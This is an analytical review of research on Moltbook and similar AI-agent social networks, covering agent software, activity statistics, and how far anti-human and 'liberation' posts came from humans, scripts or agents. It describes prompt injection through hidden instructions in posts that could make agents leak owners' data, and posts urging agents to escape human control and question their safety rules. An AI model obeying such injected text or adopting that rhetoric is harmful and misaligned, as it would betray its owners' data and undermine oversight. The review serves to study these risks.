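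Differences between agents in the Village may come from their histories as well as their models. Nearly all the agents use the same scaffold, but there is usually only one agent per model, and each has months of its own notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded one interface error after another before its plea for help, and Tekofsky doesn't know whether a fresh copy would also have come to expect everything to be broken. AI Digest once ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with different software for four months. Staff noticed no major difference in competence, but they were not comparing how the two copies treated people.

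## Moltbook in 2026: new agent software, newer models and many owners

Moltbook combined features of earlier systems. Like Chirper.ai, it let anyone add an agent. Like AI Village's agents, its agents generally could act outside the platform and knew they were AI systems. But most of them ran on their owners' computers, with models and instructions the owners chose.

Matt Schlicht, the entrepreneur behind the site, had an AI assistant write all its code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *Moltbook*, an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that he then left much of the daily work to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and banned troublemakers. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports one post on 27 January 2026, 44 the next day and about 400 the day after. On 30 January, when the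 site became widely known, agents wrote about 7,400 posts and 57,600 comments.

### How an agent took part

Agents on Moltbook usually ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs continuously on the owner's machine, connects to messaging apps and carries out tasks. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe three main parts. The gateway manages connections and runs the agent's tools. Skills are text files with instructions for particular tasks. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist without a human request.

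Joining Moltbook took a few steps:

1. The owner wrote a persona file and told the agent to read Moltbook's skill file.
2. The agent registered with the site and received an access key and a link. The owner could use the link to claim the agent, by confirming an email address and posting a code on X.
3. Following the skill file, the agent added an item to its own heartbeat checklist: if enough time had passed since its last visit, fetch Moltbook's latest instructions and follow them. The interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.
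4. On each visit the agent read the feed, and the model chose whether to comment, write a post or move on.

Agents fetched the instructions afresh each time, so Moltbook could change the behaviour of thousands of privately owned agents by editing one file on its server. Owners influenced their agents mainly through the persona file. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an agent's behaviour as the combined result of its model, the site's files and the owner's prompt. They had no data on the models or prompts, so they could not separate the effects of the three.

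OpenClaw also keeps files between sessions, and the agent can edit them, as it does when it adds Moltbook to its checklist. An agent's character could therefore change over weeks without its owner changing anything. Researchers disagree about how much the agents remembered. Li and colleagues list memory as something that Moltbook's agents had and Smallville's lacked, which is odd because Smallville's agents had a memory stream. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook's agents had no persistent memory across sessions, which is too strong for software that saves files. However, the checklist item for Moltbook only had the agent record the time of its visit, and how much else it kept probably depended on its owner's setup.

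The agents' tools mattered more on Moltbook than on Chirper.ai. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, Nolan (2026) reports that Simon Willison, a security researcher, warned about owners combining access to private emails and data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to send messages out. A post on Moltbook could contain hidden instructions, and an agent that followed them might leak its owner's data without writing anything hostile.

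Nobody knows the mix of models on Moltbook. OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT, Gemini and others, according to *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* on the Russian site Afisha Daily. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profiles. Of those, 89% named Claude, but the group is too small and self-selected to reveal much about the rest.

Most profiles made clear that the agent was an AI. About 62% described it in terms of AI or technology, and 18% called it a helper or assistant. Holtz counted the phrase "my human" 12,026 times in the first three and a half days, or about 94 times per 1,000 posts and comments. Some of these uses came from the "your human" wording in the site's skill file.

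### How many agents there were

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, explains that in its first days Moltbook had no limit on registrations and no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent. Afisha Daily reported his claim when the site showed about 1.4 million agents, so his test may have produced more than a third of them.

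That also makes Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner misleading. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles had a single agent. Both findings can be true if most of the mass-registered agents were never claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that there were no bot farms, only independent pairs of one human and one agent. Their data can't establish this, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had a default picture and no bio.

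Counting active agents is more useful. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts an agent as active if it posted or commented at least once. The revised study covers the period from launch to 6 October. Its count excludes agents that only read or voted, but includes scripts and humans posing as agents. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, gives the site's own totals for 1 October.

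| What is counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered by the end of January | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Registered by 1 October | 2.92 million | Exame |
| Verified and linked to a human by 1 October | 214,000 | Exame |
| Posted or commented at least once by 6 October | 184,909 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Posted or commented in the busiest week | about 124,000 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Posted or commented at least five times by 9 March | 53,809 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |

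De Marzo and colleagues say that about 12% of registered agents were active, but they divide an October count of active agents by the number registered in the site's first days. With October's registered total, the share is about 6%. Counts of active agents also depend on who collected the data. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,852 agents in the first 40 days, fewer than De Marzo and colleagues found in a single week of the same period.

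### Meta's purchase and the site since then

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. It said the deal "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, in the German broadcaster DW, 2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. Meta did not disclose the price, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

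By then most of the agents from the launch had left. The number of agents active each week fell to less than a tenth of its peak, and by October only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. The site still received about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, because the remaining agents posted and commented so often.

Exame analysed 24,538 posts, sampled at four fixed times a day. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest during the launch period. One of them, vina, averaged 410 posts a day, although the site's published limit was one every 30 minutes.

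The subjects of posts also changed. The share with words related to consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Exame does not attribute the change to Meta, since the sharpest shift came in June, three months after the purchase. The shift may reflect the interests of a few owners rather than a general change among agents, because ten accounts write half the posts.

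### The lobster religion and the empty communities

The best-known thing that Moltbook's agents supposedly created together was Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters. One owner said that his agent had invented it while he slept, built a website for it and started preaching. The site listed 64 "prophets", who could each add verses to the religion's scripture.

According to Afisha Daily, its five tenets are that memory is sacred, the shell can change, one should serve without being subservient, the heartbeat is prayer and context is consciousness. Most of this vocabulary comes from OpenClaw, whose agents save memories to files, wake on a heartbeat and work only from what is in their context. The lobsters probably came from the software too, given names like Moltbot and OpenClaw. A model with this vocabulary in its prompt could easily have turned it into a creed. It is unknown whether the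 owner suggested the idea, and the claim that he was asleep comes only from him.

In Project Sid, by contrast, the researchers had created the priests. Exame found references to Crustafarianism in 16.7% of sampled posts from the early period and 0.7% from June to September. Like the tally of Project Sid's converts, this is a keyword count, so it includes jokes and objections. The drop still suggests that the religion was a fad of the first weeks after launch.

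Most of Moltbook's communities, called submolts after Reddit's subreddits, were even shorter-lived. Any agent could create one. Holtz found 4,532 submolts after three and a half days, 98% of them created on 30 January, but only 486 had received a post. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 5,400 submolts had at least one post, with a median of two posts each.

The communities that survived rarely stayed on topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found nearly all of them, in similar proportions, in 92.5% of the communities with enough posts to analyse. The community named "travel" had no posts about travel. A single community, "general", held 63% of all posts, partly because every posting example in the site's instructions used it as the destination, and partly because of automated posts that created cryptocurrency tokens, which made up 64% of that community's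 content.

Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same names over Moltbook's first two weeks. About a third of Moltbook's agents posted in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of Reddit's users. The top 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of the content, compared with 13.5% for the top 1% of Reddit's users. When the researchers looked only at agents that posted in a single community, Moltbook's communities were at least as distinct from each other as Reddit's. This suggests that Moltbook's communities resembled each other largely because the same agents posted in several of them.

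### Patterns that resemble Reddit

De Marzo and colleagues asked whether activity on Moltbook follows the statistical patterns found on human platforms. They collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Before the analysis, they removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These posts were less than 1% of the total but held about half of all stored comments, so any rate per comment on Moltbook depends heavily on how researchers treat spam.

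In several ways the result looked like Reddit or Twitter. Most posts got little attention and a few got a great deal. New comments also dried up in a familiar way. De Marzo and colleagues measured how much a post's comment total grew, in proportion, every half hour, and found that this growth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age. (The fitted curve is a little steeper. Between one hour and ten hours, growth falls about 17-fold instead of tenfold.)

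Upvotes behaved differently. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook the relationship was

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

so ten times the comments brought only about six times the upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues think upvotes and comments came apart because the site's checklist called for comments but, until March, not for upvotes. That would explain a general shortage of upvotes, but, as De Marzo and colleagues point out, a uniform reluctance to upvote would leave the exponent at 1. The low exponent also persisted long after March. They tested several other explanations, such as downvotes and the author's standing, and rejected them all.

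Holtz cautions that such large-scale patterns also arise in networks without social exchange. A feed that shows popular posts to everyone will concentrate comments on a few of them, even if no agent takes an interest in the others. To find out whether agents were responding to each other, researchers had to look at smaller units, such as threads and pairs of agents.

### Replies that went one way

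Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with at least one comment, no comment ever received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues, who looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments, report 13.2%. A thread with one comment can't contain a reply to that comment, so the first figure partly reflects how many threads were tiny. The larger discussions did contain some back-and-forth, but their median depth was three levels, however many comments they had.

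Only 8.6% of agents that posted commented in their own threads, compared with 30% to 40% on Reddit. The first comment on a post, if there was one, typically arrived within 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues also ran a classifier trained on human debates, which found no argumentative link between 64.6% of comments and the text they answered, and disagreement in 0.01%. The classifier may have missed disagreement in forms that people don't use, but other measures also point to very little friction. Downvotes were about 0.3% of all votes, and Goyal and colleagues found that agents' posts used angry words about a quarter as often as posts in the matching Reddit communities.

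Reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways, was also low. Zerhoudi and colleagues drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first had replied to the second, which gave 1,151,825 links, and report that 18,855 were reciprocal, or 3.3%. The percentage is right only if 18,855 is the number of pairs, each made up of two links:

reciprocity = (2 × 18,855) ÷ 1,151,825 = 3.3%

Holtz found 19.7%, six times as much, in the first three and a half days. The early site had only about 6,000 active agents, so any two were more likely to meet again. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some replies deep inside threads, where mutual exchanges are most likely, although they collected 7,243 of the busiest threads a second time to reduce the problem.

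The 3.3% on Moltbook is for returned replies, while the 42.8% that Hashemi and Macy found on Chirper.ai is for returned follows, so the gap doesn't show that Moltbook's agents were much less sociable. A follow stays in place until someone withdraws it, so the other agent can return it months later. To return a reply, an agent has to come across something the first agent wrote and choose to answer it. Agents on Moltbook often had little time to do this, since 92.7% of those with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting and commenting by the last two days of the 40-day study.

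Researchers also can't directly calculate how often follows are reciprocated on Moltbook. Holtz notes that the site's data include each agent's follower count but not the full list of who follows whom. Even with that list, the comparison would partly reflect Moltbook's instruction to agents, in place until 25 February, to be "VERY selective" about following.

### Whether agents influenced each other

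Li and colleagues tested directly whether Moltbook's agents changed in response to the site. They turned each of 290,251 posts from the launch to 8 February into a vector, as Hashemi and Macy had done with posts from Chirper.ai.

First they compared the earlier half of each agent's posts with the later half, for agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed only modestly, and the busiest changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as toward it.

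Next they looked at votes. For each run of ten posts by an agent, they identified the three best-scoring and three worst-scoring posts, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the best-scoring ones. They were no closer than in the same calculation with randomly shuffled scores. This is a fairly weak test, because more than half of Moltbook's posts got no upvotes, so many "best" and "worst" posts may have had nearly the same score.

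The third test is the most relevant to the spread of hostility. When an agent commented on a post, Li and colleagues compared that post with the agent's own 20 posts before and 20 posts after:

influence = similarity of the next 20 posts − similarity of the previous 20 posts

The result centred on zero and was similar to the result for randomly chosen posts from the same day. On average, commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

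The test would miss some kinds of influence. One comment among hundreds is unlikely to change 20 posts much, and an agent that picked up a hostile tone might show it in comments, which the test ignores. The test also covered only agents that posted a lot within 12 days. Some of the heaviest users were not typical, since three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments in the data. Averages could also hide a small group of agents that strongly influenced each other.

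Li and colleagues also looked for lasting leaders. Each day they ranked agents by PageRank, a measure that counts attention from prominent agents more heavily. Only a handful stood out on any day, and they kept changing. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. In the wider data, 81% of posts got comments, so many of the questions may have gone unanswered partly because few agents saw them.

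Hashemi and Macy had reported that connected agents on Chirper.ai became much more alike over a year, which seems to contradict the Moltbook result. But Li and colleagues studied the effect of single comments over 12 days, whereas agents on Chirper.ai had months to follow each other and see each other's posts. The Chirper.ai evidence was also mixed, since the stricter test by Fadaei and colleagues found little influence before December 2023, more than seven months after the launch. Li and colleagues' data could not have revealed an effect that slow. A fair comparison would apply the same test to both sites over the same length of time, and De Marzo and colleagues' public data would now allow this for Moltbook.

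### What happened when the site changed its instructions

The site's own files may have influenced agents more than the agents influenced each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated six changes to the files using copies saved by the Internet Archive, then compared activity before and after each change. The first, a limit on comments, had no visible effect.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
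|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of about every four hours | Posts with at least one comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | At most 3 posts and 20 comments on an agent's first day | New agents' first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 on average |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
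| 25 February | A maths puzzle before posts appear, and looser advice on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies on one's own posts first and a step for upvoting | Comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits worked at once and that advice had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Their conclusion is plausible, but they overstate how well the figures support it. After 8 February, new agents averaged about 0.4 comments although the rules still allowed them 20, so the limit can't explain the low average. A more likely cause is that a different kind of agent was joining, since a few days later the site had a wave of bulk posting with hardly any comments.

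The effect of the cryptocurrency ban is similarly unclear. The number of cryptocurrency posts in "general" fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Total posting there must therefore have fallen by about 80%, so the ban may have had little effect.

The March checklist is the clearest test of whether agents followed its steps. It made answering comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the original poster took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, which may have been too few. The same rewrite discouraged needless posts, and posting then fell steeply, which is better evidence that the file influenced agents. Some agents may have ignored it altogether, since a script that posts every three minutes does not need to fetch a checklist every 30 minutes.

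## How much hostility toward humans appeared on Moltbook, and who caused it

At the end of January 2026, a Moltbook agent named "evil" published "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called humans a failure "made of rot and greed" and promised to end their age. One section was titled "The Human Plague", according to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*. Futurism reported that Bryan Johnson, a technology investor, shared a screenshot of the post. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* reported that many people on X found Moltbook terrifying, and that the agent seemed to have disappeared from the site.

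News reports mixed the manifesto with posts that were not anti-human. In "The humans are screenshotting us", an agent complained that people were sharing agents' conversations as evidence of a conspiracy. Another agent asked "Anyone know how to sell your human?" and listed its owner's features, with special offers.

Doubts about who had written the posts came just as quickly. Tech Brew (2026) pointed to many identically worded messages and to a viral post in which an agent described a conversation with its owner that never happened. 404 Media revealed that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and Fortune (2026) noted that nobody could verify who had written a post. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

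### What a keyword search catches

The main count of anti-human posts comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran a keyword search on an archive covering 28 January to 5 February. They found 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human ones (9.92%) among 137,485 posts by 27,269 agents. They do not publish their keywords or a manual check of the matches, and they warn that the method can overcount or undercount.

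Li made a similar count but published the keywords: "anti-human", "humans are", "obsolete", "replace humanity" and "superior to humans". The table shows how they apply to phrases from four real posts.

| Phrase | Matches a keyword? | Hostile to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans are a failure" | Yes | Yes |
| "The humans are screenshotting us" | Yes | No, a complaint about screenshots |
| "AI Agents United – No more humans" | No | Yes, at face value |
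| "Anyone know how to sell your human?" | No | No, a joke |

Keyword matching misclassifies two of the four examples. These examples can't give an error rate, but they show that the method both flags posts that aren't hostile and misses posts that are. Parodies also produce false matches, as do replies that quote the manifesto to condemn it.

Some of the 13,644 pro-human posts may show only that assistant models are polite and that Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to mention their owners, if a stock phrase such as "happy to help my human" was enough for a match. The ratio of 21 to 1 is therefore a rough guide to what agents wrote, and is less reliable as a measure of any opinion they had of humanity.

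Li found anti-human keywords in 0.43% of posts before the site's outage at the start of February, close to Zhang and colleagues' 0.47%. The agreement is only weak evidence that either figure is accurate, because both come from keyword searches that covered many of the same posts.

### One agent, 4,535 posts

Both counts seem to have missed what was probably the most repeated anti-human slogan on the site. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts from before 1 February and grouped the nearly identical ones. The largest group contained 4,535 posts, all by an agent named Hackerclaw, which repeated slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans" less than ten seconds apart.

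Those posts made up 10.2% of the dataset, and a single agent wrote them, out of 12,684 that had created a post or a community. Zhang and colleagues' total of 646 can't include them. Either their archive lacked most of the posts, or their keywords didn't match the slogan. The anti-human share of Moltbook's early posts could be about half a percent or more than 10%, depending on how a researcher treats this agent.

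Li's data contain 118 copies of a longer version that begins "Karma for Karma". Karma is the score agents earn from votes, so the slogan seems to have come with an offer to trade votes. Hackerclaw also posted at a pace that suggests a script rather than an agent waking on its heartbeat. Whoever set it up may have wanted points, attention or a laugh, but it's impossible to tell which from the text alone.

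Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, also rated how harmful posts were. Two annotators labelled 381 randomly chosen posts by topic and toxicity. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched their labels 92% of the time, and the researchers used it to label the rest.

| Level | What it covers | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | Normal discussion | 73.0% |
| 1, edgy | Irony, exaggeration, mild provocation | 8.4% |
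| 2, toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 10.4% |
| 3, manipulative | Love-bombing, anti-human rhetoric, fear appeals, demands for obedience | 6.7% |
| 4, malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 1.4% |

No level covers only hostility toward humans. Level 3 includes anti-human rhetoric among other items, but "No more humans" could also be classified as hate speech, which is in level 2.

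Agents published 86% of the study's level 2 posts in a single hour, from 16:00 to 17:00 UTC on 31 January. In that hour, 3,987 of about 7,490 posts were at level 2. Without that hour, the level 2 share of all posts falls from 10.4% to about 1.8%.

The same hour affects the comparison between topics. Jiang and colleagues sorted posts into nine topics and rated 93% of technology posts as safe, compared with 50% of "viewpoint" posts (philosophy and other abstract opinions) and 40% of political ones. But a third of viewpoint posts came from that hour, so the burst may account for much of that topic's toxicity.

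Jiang and colleagues interpret the burst partly as crowd behaviour, comparing it to deindividuation, in which people in a group lose their individual judgment. They also point to a post called "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", which rejected the idea that agents are tools and appeared 47 minutes before the hour began. Across all hours, busier ones tended to have a larger share of harmful posts (correlation 0.77).

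Hackerclaw's flood of posts is a simpler explanation. The paper doesn't give the time of the flood, but if most of it fell in that hour, it would account for most of the hour's 4,995 posts at levels 2 to 4. The correlation across hours may also partly reflect the site's growth, since its first days had few posts and almost no harmful ones. "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" was promoting a cryptocurrency, $SHIPYARD, so its rebellious language may have been a sales pitch.

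### Anger and quarrels

Two other studies measured tone and conflict, which are easy to confuse with hostility toward humans. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) ran an emotion classifier on 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found that anger was the main emotion in only 63. A separate classifier rated 13.9% of posts as negative, 19.5% as positive and the rest as neutral.

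Zhang and colleagues found ten times that many anti-human posts in a smaller set of posts from roughly the same period. Most of the posts they counted therefore probably didn't register as angry, because they were calm or joking or had matched the keywords by mistake, so a low anger score is weak evidence that agents were friendly to humans.

*MoltNet* measured conflict, which it defines as open antagonism toward another agent. An attack on humanity would not count unless it also attacked an agent.

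| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Posts with anti-human keywords | 0.47% |
| Li | Posts with anti-human keywords | 0.43% before the outage, 0.06% after |
| Jiang and colleagues | Manipulative posts, including anti-human ones | 6.7% |
| Brach and colleagues | Posts with anger as the main emotion | 0.03% |
| *MoltNet* | Posts hostile to another agent, in a sample of 6,814 | 4.4% |

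### What the upvotes measured

The most upvoted posts seem more hostile. Zhang and colleagues list four with between 586,000 and 731,000 points each. Three urged agents to free themselves from human control, and the researchers describe the language of one of these as "liberation" rhetoric that encouraged agents to question their safety guidelines. They cite the fourth, "NUCLEAR WAR", as an example of a viral anti-human manifesto. They conclude that Moltbook's ranking system amplified hostile content.

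The scores are far too high to be a count of agents' opinions. Only about 10,000 agents were active in the busiest 24 hours, so 731,000 points would be about 73 points for each of them. Another post in the same archive described a fault in the voting system that an agent could exploit by sending many votes at once.

Three of the four top posts also came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, accounts that Li identifies as part of a bot farm. Together with a fourth account, WinWard, they wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those Li collected for the first ten days. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp were from 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four accounts, but considers several operators possible because the comments were so varied. Coordinated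 accounts and a voting fault are a likelier explanation for the posts' scores than mass approval, though neither study shows that the farm inflated its own scores.

Votes were unreliable in other ways too. Seven of the ten most upvoted posts in Jiang and colleagues' data were also among the ten most downvoted, so upvotes and downvotes both partly measured visibility. One popular post openly tried to trick agents into upvoting it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

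Average scores mean little when votes are this concentrated. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts (their term for posts that try to manipulate or exploit agents, including anti-human rhetoric) averaged 309 points, six times the average for other posts. But a single post with 730,000 points would raise the average of 10,000 posts by 73.

The "total purge" manifesto scored only 190. It received 2,966 comments, but that may not reflect intense interest, because more than half of all comments in the archive were exact copies of a template, and one text appeared 10,637 times.

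### Telling a timer from a person

Li tried to work out which agents had a human prompting them, on the idea that a heartbeat spaces posts more evenly than a person does. The method has four steps:

1. Take each agent with at least five posts and list the times of its posts, ignoring its comments.
2. Calculate the intervals between consecutive posts, leaving out any shorter than a second.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the intervals (a measure of how much they vary) by their average. The result is the coefficient of variation, or CoV.
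4. Class the agent as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and ambiguous if it is in between.

These two posting histories are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Times of posts | 09:00, 13:00, 17:30, 21:00, 01:00 | 09:00, 09:30, 10:00, 00:00, 01:00 |
| Intervals in hours | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 14, 1 |
| Average interval | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 5.78 |
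| CoV | 0.09 | 1.44 |

Agent A and Agent B each posted five times in 16 hours. Agent A seems to have run on a timer, while someone seems to have used Agent B in the morning and come back to it at midnight.

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Of 55,932 agents, only 9,838 had posted often enough to be classified. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

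The idea is sensible, but an agent can post irregularly without any human prompting, because it need not post on every visit. Suppose an agent wakes exactly on time and posts on a random share p of its visits. In the long run,

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on every visit has a CoV of 0. The CoV is 0.71 if it posts on half of its visits and 0.87 if it posts on a quarter, and the method would classify it as ambiguous in both of those cases.

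A bigger problem is that the outage could make regular agents look irregular. After the security breach, Moltbook closed and reset every agent's access key. Li says it was down for 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two days before a 44-hour closure and two days after it would have 24 intervals of four hours and one of 48. That gives a CoV of 1.5, so the method would class the agent as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li describes no correction for the gap. The site's switch to more frequent visits on 5 February could have had a similar effect.

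This also undermines Li's main test of the method. Of the agents that posted within six hours of the reopening, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes to mean that people brought their agents back first. But agents that returned so quickly had probably posted before the closure, so the long gap would have raised their CoV. Li also compares the 87.7% with an overall figure of 36.9%, which fits the first version of the study, although the figure in the second version is 54.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts this interpretation by writing that the heartbeat-driven agents resumed first.

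The first version of Li's paper had more support from other evidence. Li found that irregular agents wrote more promotional posts and more often belonged to X accounts with no followers. Both associations disappeared in the second version, which used more data and a different definition of CoV.

### Who started the anti-human posts

Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention.

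| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall in share of posts after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Site's instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

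Li emphasises that no theme started with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li's method could classify only four of the first posters, and 84.7% of all classified agents were not autonomous, so four classified agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The timing of the anti-human posts is inconclusive. The first matching post appeared at 01:01 UTC on 30 January, from an agent with a CoV of 0.881. A heartbeat agent that posted on 22% of its visits would have about the same CoV. Li doesn't name the account, so it may or may not be the one called "evil", and the authorship of the "total purge" manifesto remains unknown.

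Li attributes the manifestos to humans mainly because the share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. The first version of the study made the same argument from a threefold fall. The second adds a rule that any fall of more than twofold suggests human involvement, but five of the six themes fell that much, so the rule hardly distinguishes between them.

The size of the fall offers some support for Li's view, because someone who had posted a manifesto as a joke might not have bothered to reconnect the agent. But people could also have tired of the joke, moderators could have removed hostile accounts, or a surge in other posts could have reduced the anti-human share.

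People probably caused most of the hostility, and there is better evidence for this than the CoV. Hackerclaw's thousands of slogans look scripted, $SHIPYARD's call to disobey advertised a token, and a bot farm wrote three of the best-known appeals for autonomy. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cautions that one person may control several agents and that humans imitating agents may have written some posts.

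The timing of activity on Moltbook also suggests that the agents' human owners were involved. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and infer that people ran most agents interactively. That inference goes a little too far, because an agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night would follow the same daily pattern without anyone prompting it. The pattern also doesn't show which posts the owners asked for.

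Even a perfect timing test would class an agent as autonomous if it posted on schedule from a hostile persona that its owner had written. *When Agents Talk* describes how an owner's files can set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Researchers can't easily check for such instructions because they don't have the files. *MoltNet* compared posts with agents' public profiles and found that only 19% were a close match. This is weak evidence that personas had little effect, because a public profile may leave out most of what the owner wrote in the persona file.

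### Whether other agents took it up

In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks about the causes and effects of what agents write, setting aside whether they "really" care about it. By that standard, hostility that a person started, even with a manifesto written as a prank, would be serious if thousands of agents adopted it and acted differently as a result.

Zhang and colleagues classed 17.0% of agents' replies to attack posts as philosophical engagement, 7.5% as defensive (warnings or reports), 4.9% as compliant and the rest as neutral. They worry that agents treated dangerous posts as interesting topics for discussion. But agents can discuss an idea without adopting it, and more of the replies were defensive than compliant.

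These figures are also a poor guide to anti-human posts. Three other kinds of attack, including attempts to talk agents out of their rules, made up 97.1% of the 15,915 cases. Anti-human rhetoric and three more kinds made up the remaining 2.9%, so at most about 460 cases were anti-human rhetoric. Zhang and colleagues also report that 17% of replies took the "total purge" manifesto seriously as philosophy, but that may be the overall figure rather than one specific to the manifesto.

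Li reports that 97.1% of anti-human content was in top-level posts, although comments outnumbered posts by about two to one in the data. Commenters therefore seldom used anti-human phrases, but the search would have missed replies that simply agreed with a hostile post, such as "well said".

Li also argues that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to each other, halving in about 0.6 steps down a thread. Li bases this on message length. In threads started by human-influenced agents, the average length fell from 119 words in the first post to 16 words two levels down. Short replies can still be hostile, so message length can't show whether an idea died out.

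*MoltNet* gives the best evidence that hostility of some kind spreads. After a hostile post, 14.6% of comments were hostile, compared with 5.2% after other posts. After a hostile first comment, the share was 11.6%, compared with 3.0% otherwise. Imitation may not explain all of the difference, because some topics may provoke both hostile posts and hostile comments. Since the study counted hostility toward agents, a thread in which agents attacked the author of an anti-human manifesto would have counted as a spread of conflict.

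*MoltNet* also concludes that agents tend to disengage from conflict, because 99.4% of hostile comments got no reply. But hardly any comments on Moltbook got replies, whatever their tone. Without the reply rate for friendly comments, we can't tell whether agents were avoiding conflict or ignoring hostile comments as they did most others. Of the few replies to hostile comments, 64.3% were neutral, 21.4% tried to calm things down and 14.3% were hostile. Those percentages would fit a sample of only 14 replies, split nine, three and two.

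Some agents may also have avoided arguments because they were instructed to. *MoltNet* attributes the lack of escalation to the agents' restraint, but *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a rules file that tells an agent not to engage with provocative posts and to disengage if another agent challenges it.

Agents sometimes rejected a post openly. Jiang and colleagues found that two posts drew mostly downvotes. One asked agents to run a command on their computers, and the other was by an author who claimed to be a human who had hacked into the site. These are only two cases, and the voting system was so unreliable that the downvotes are not much more trustworthy than the upvotes.

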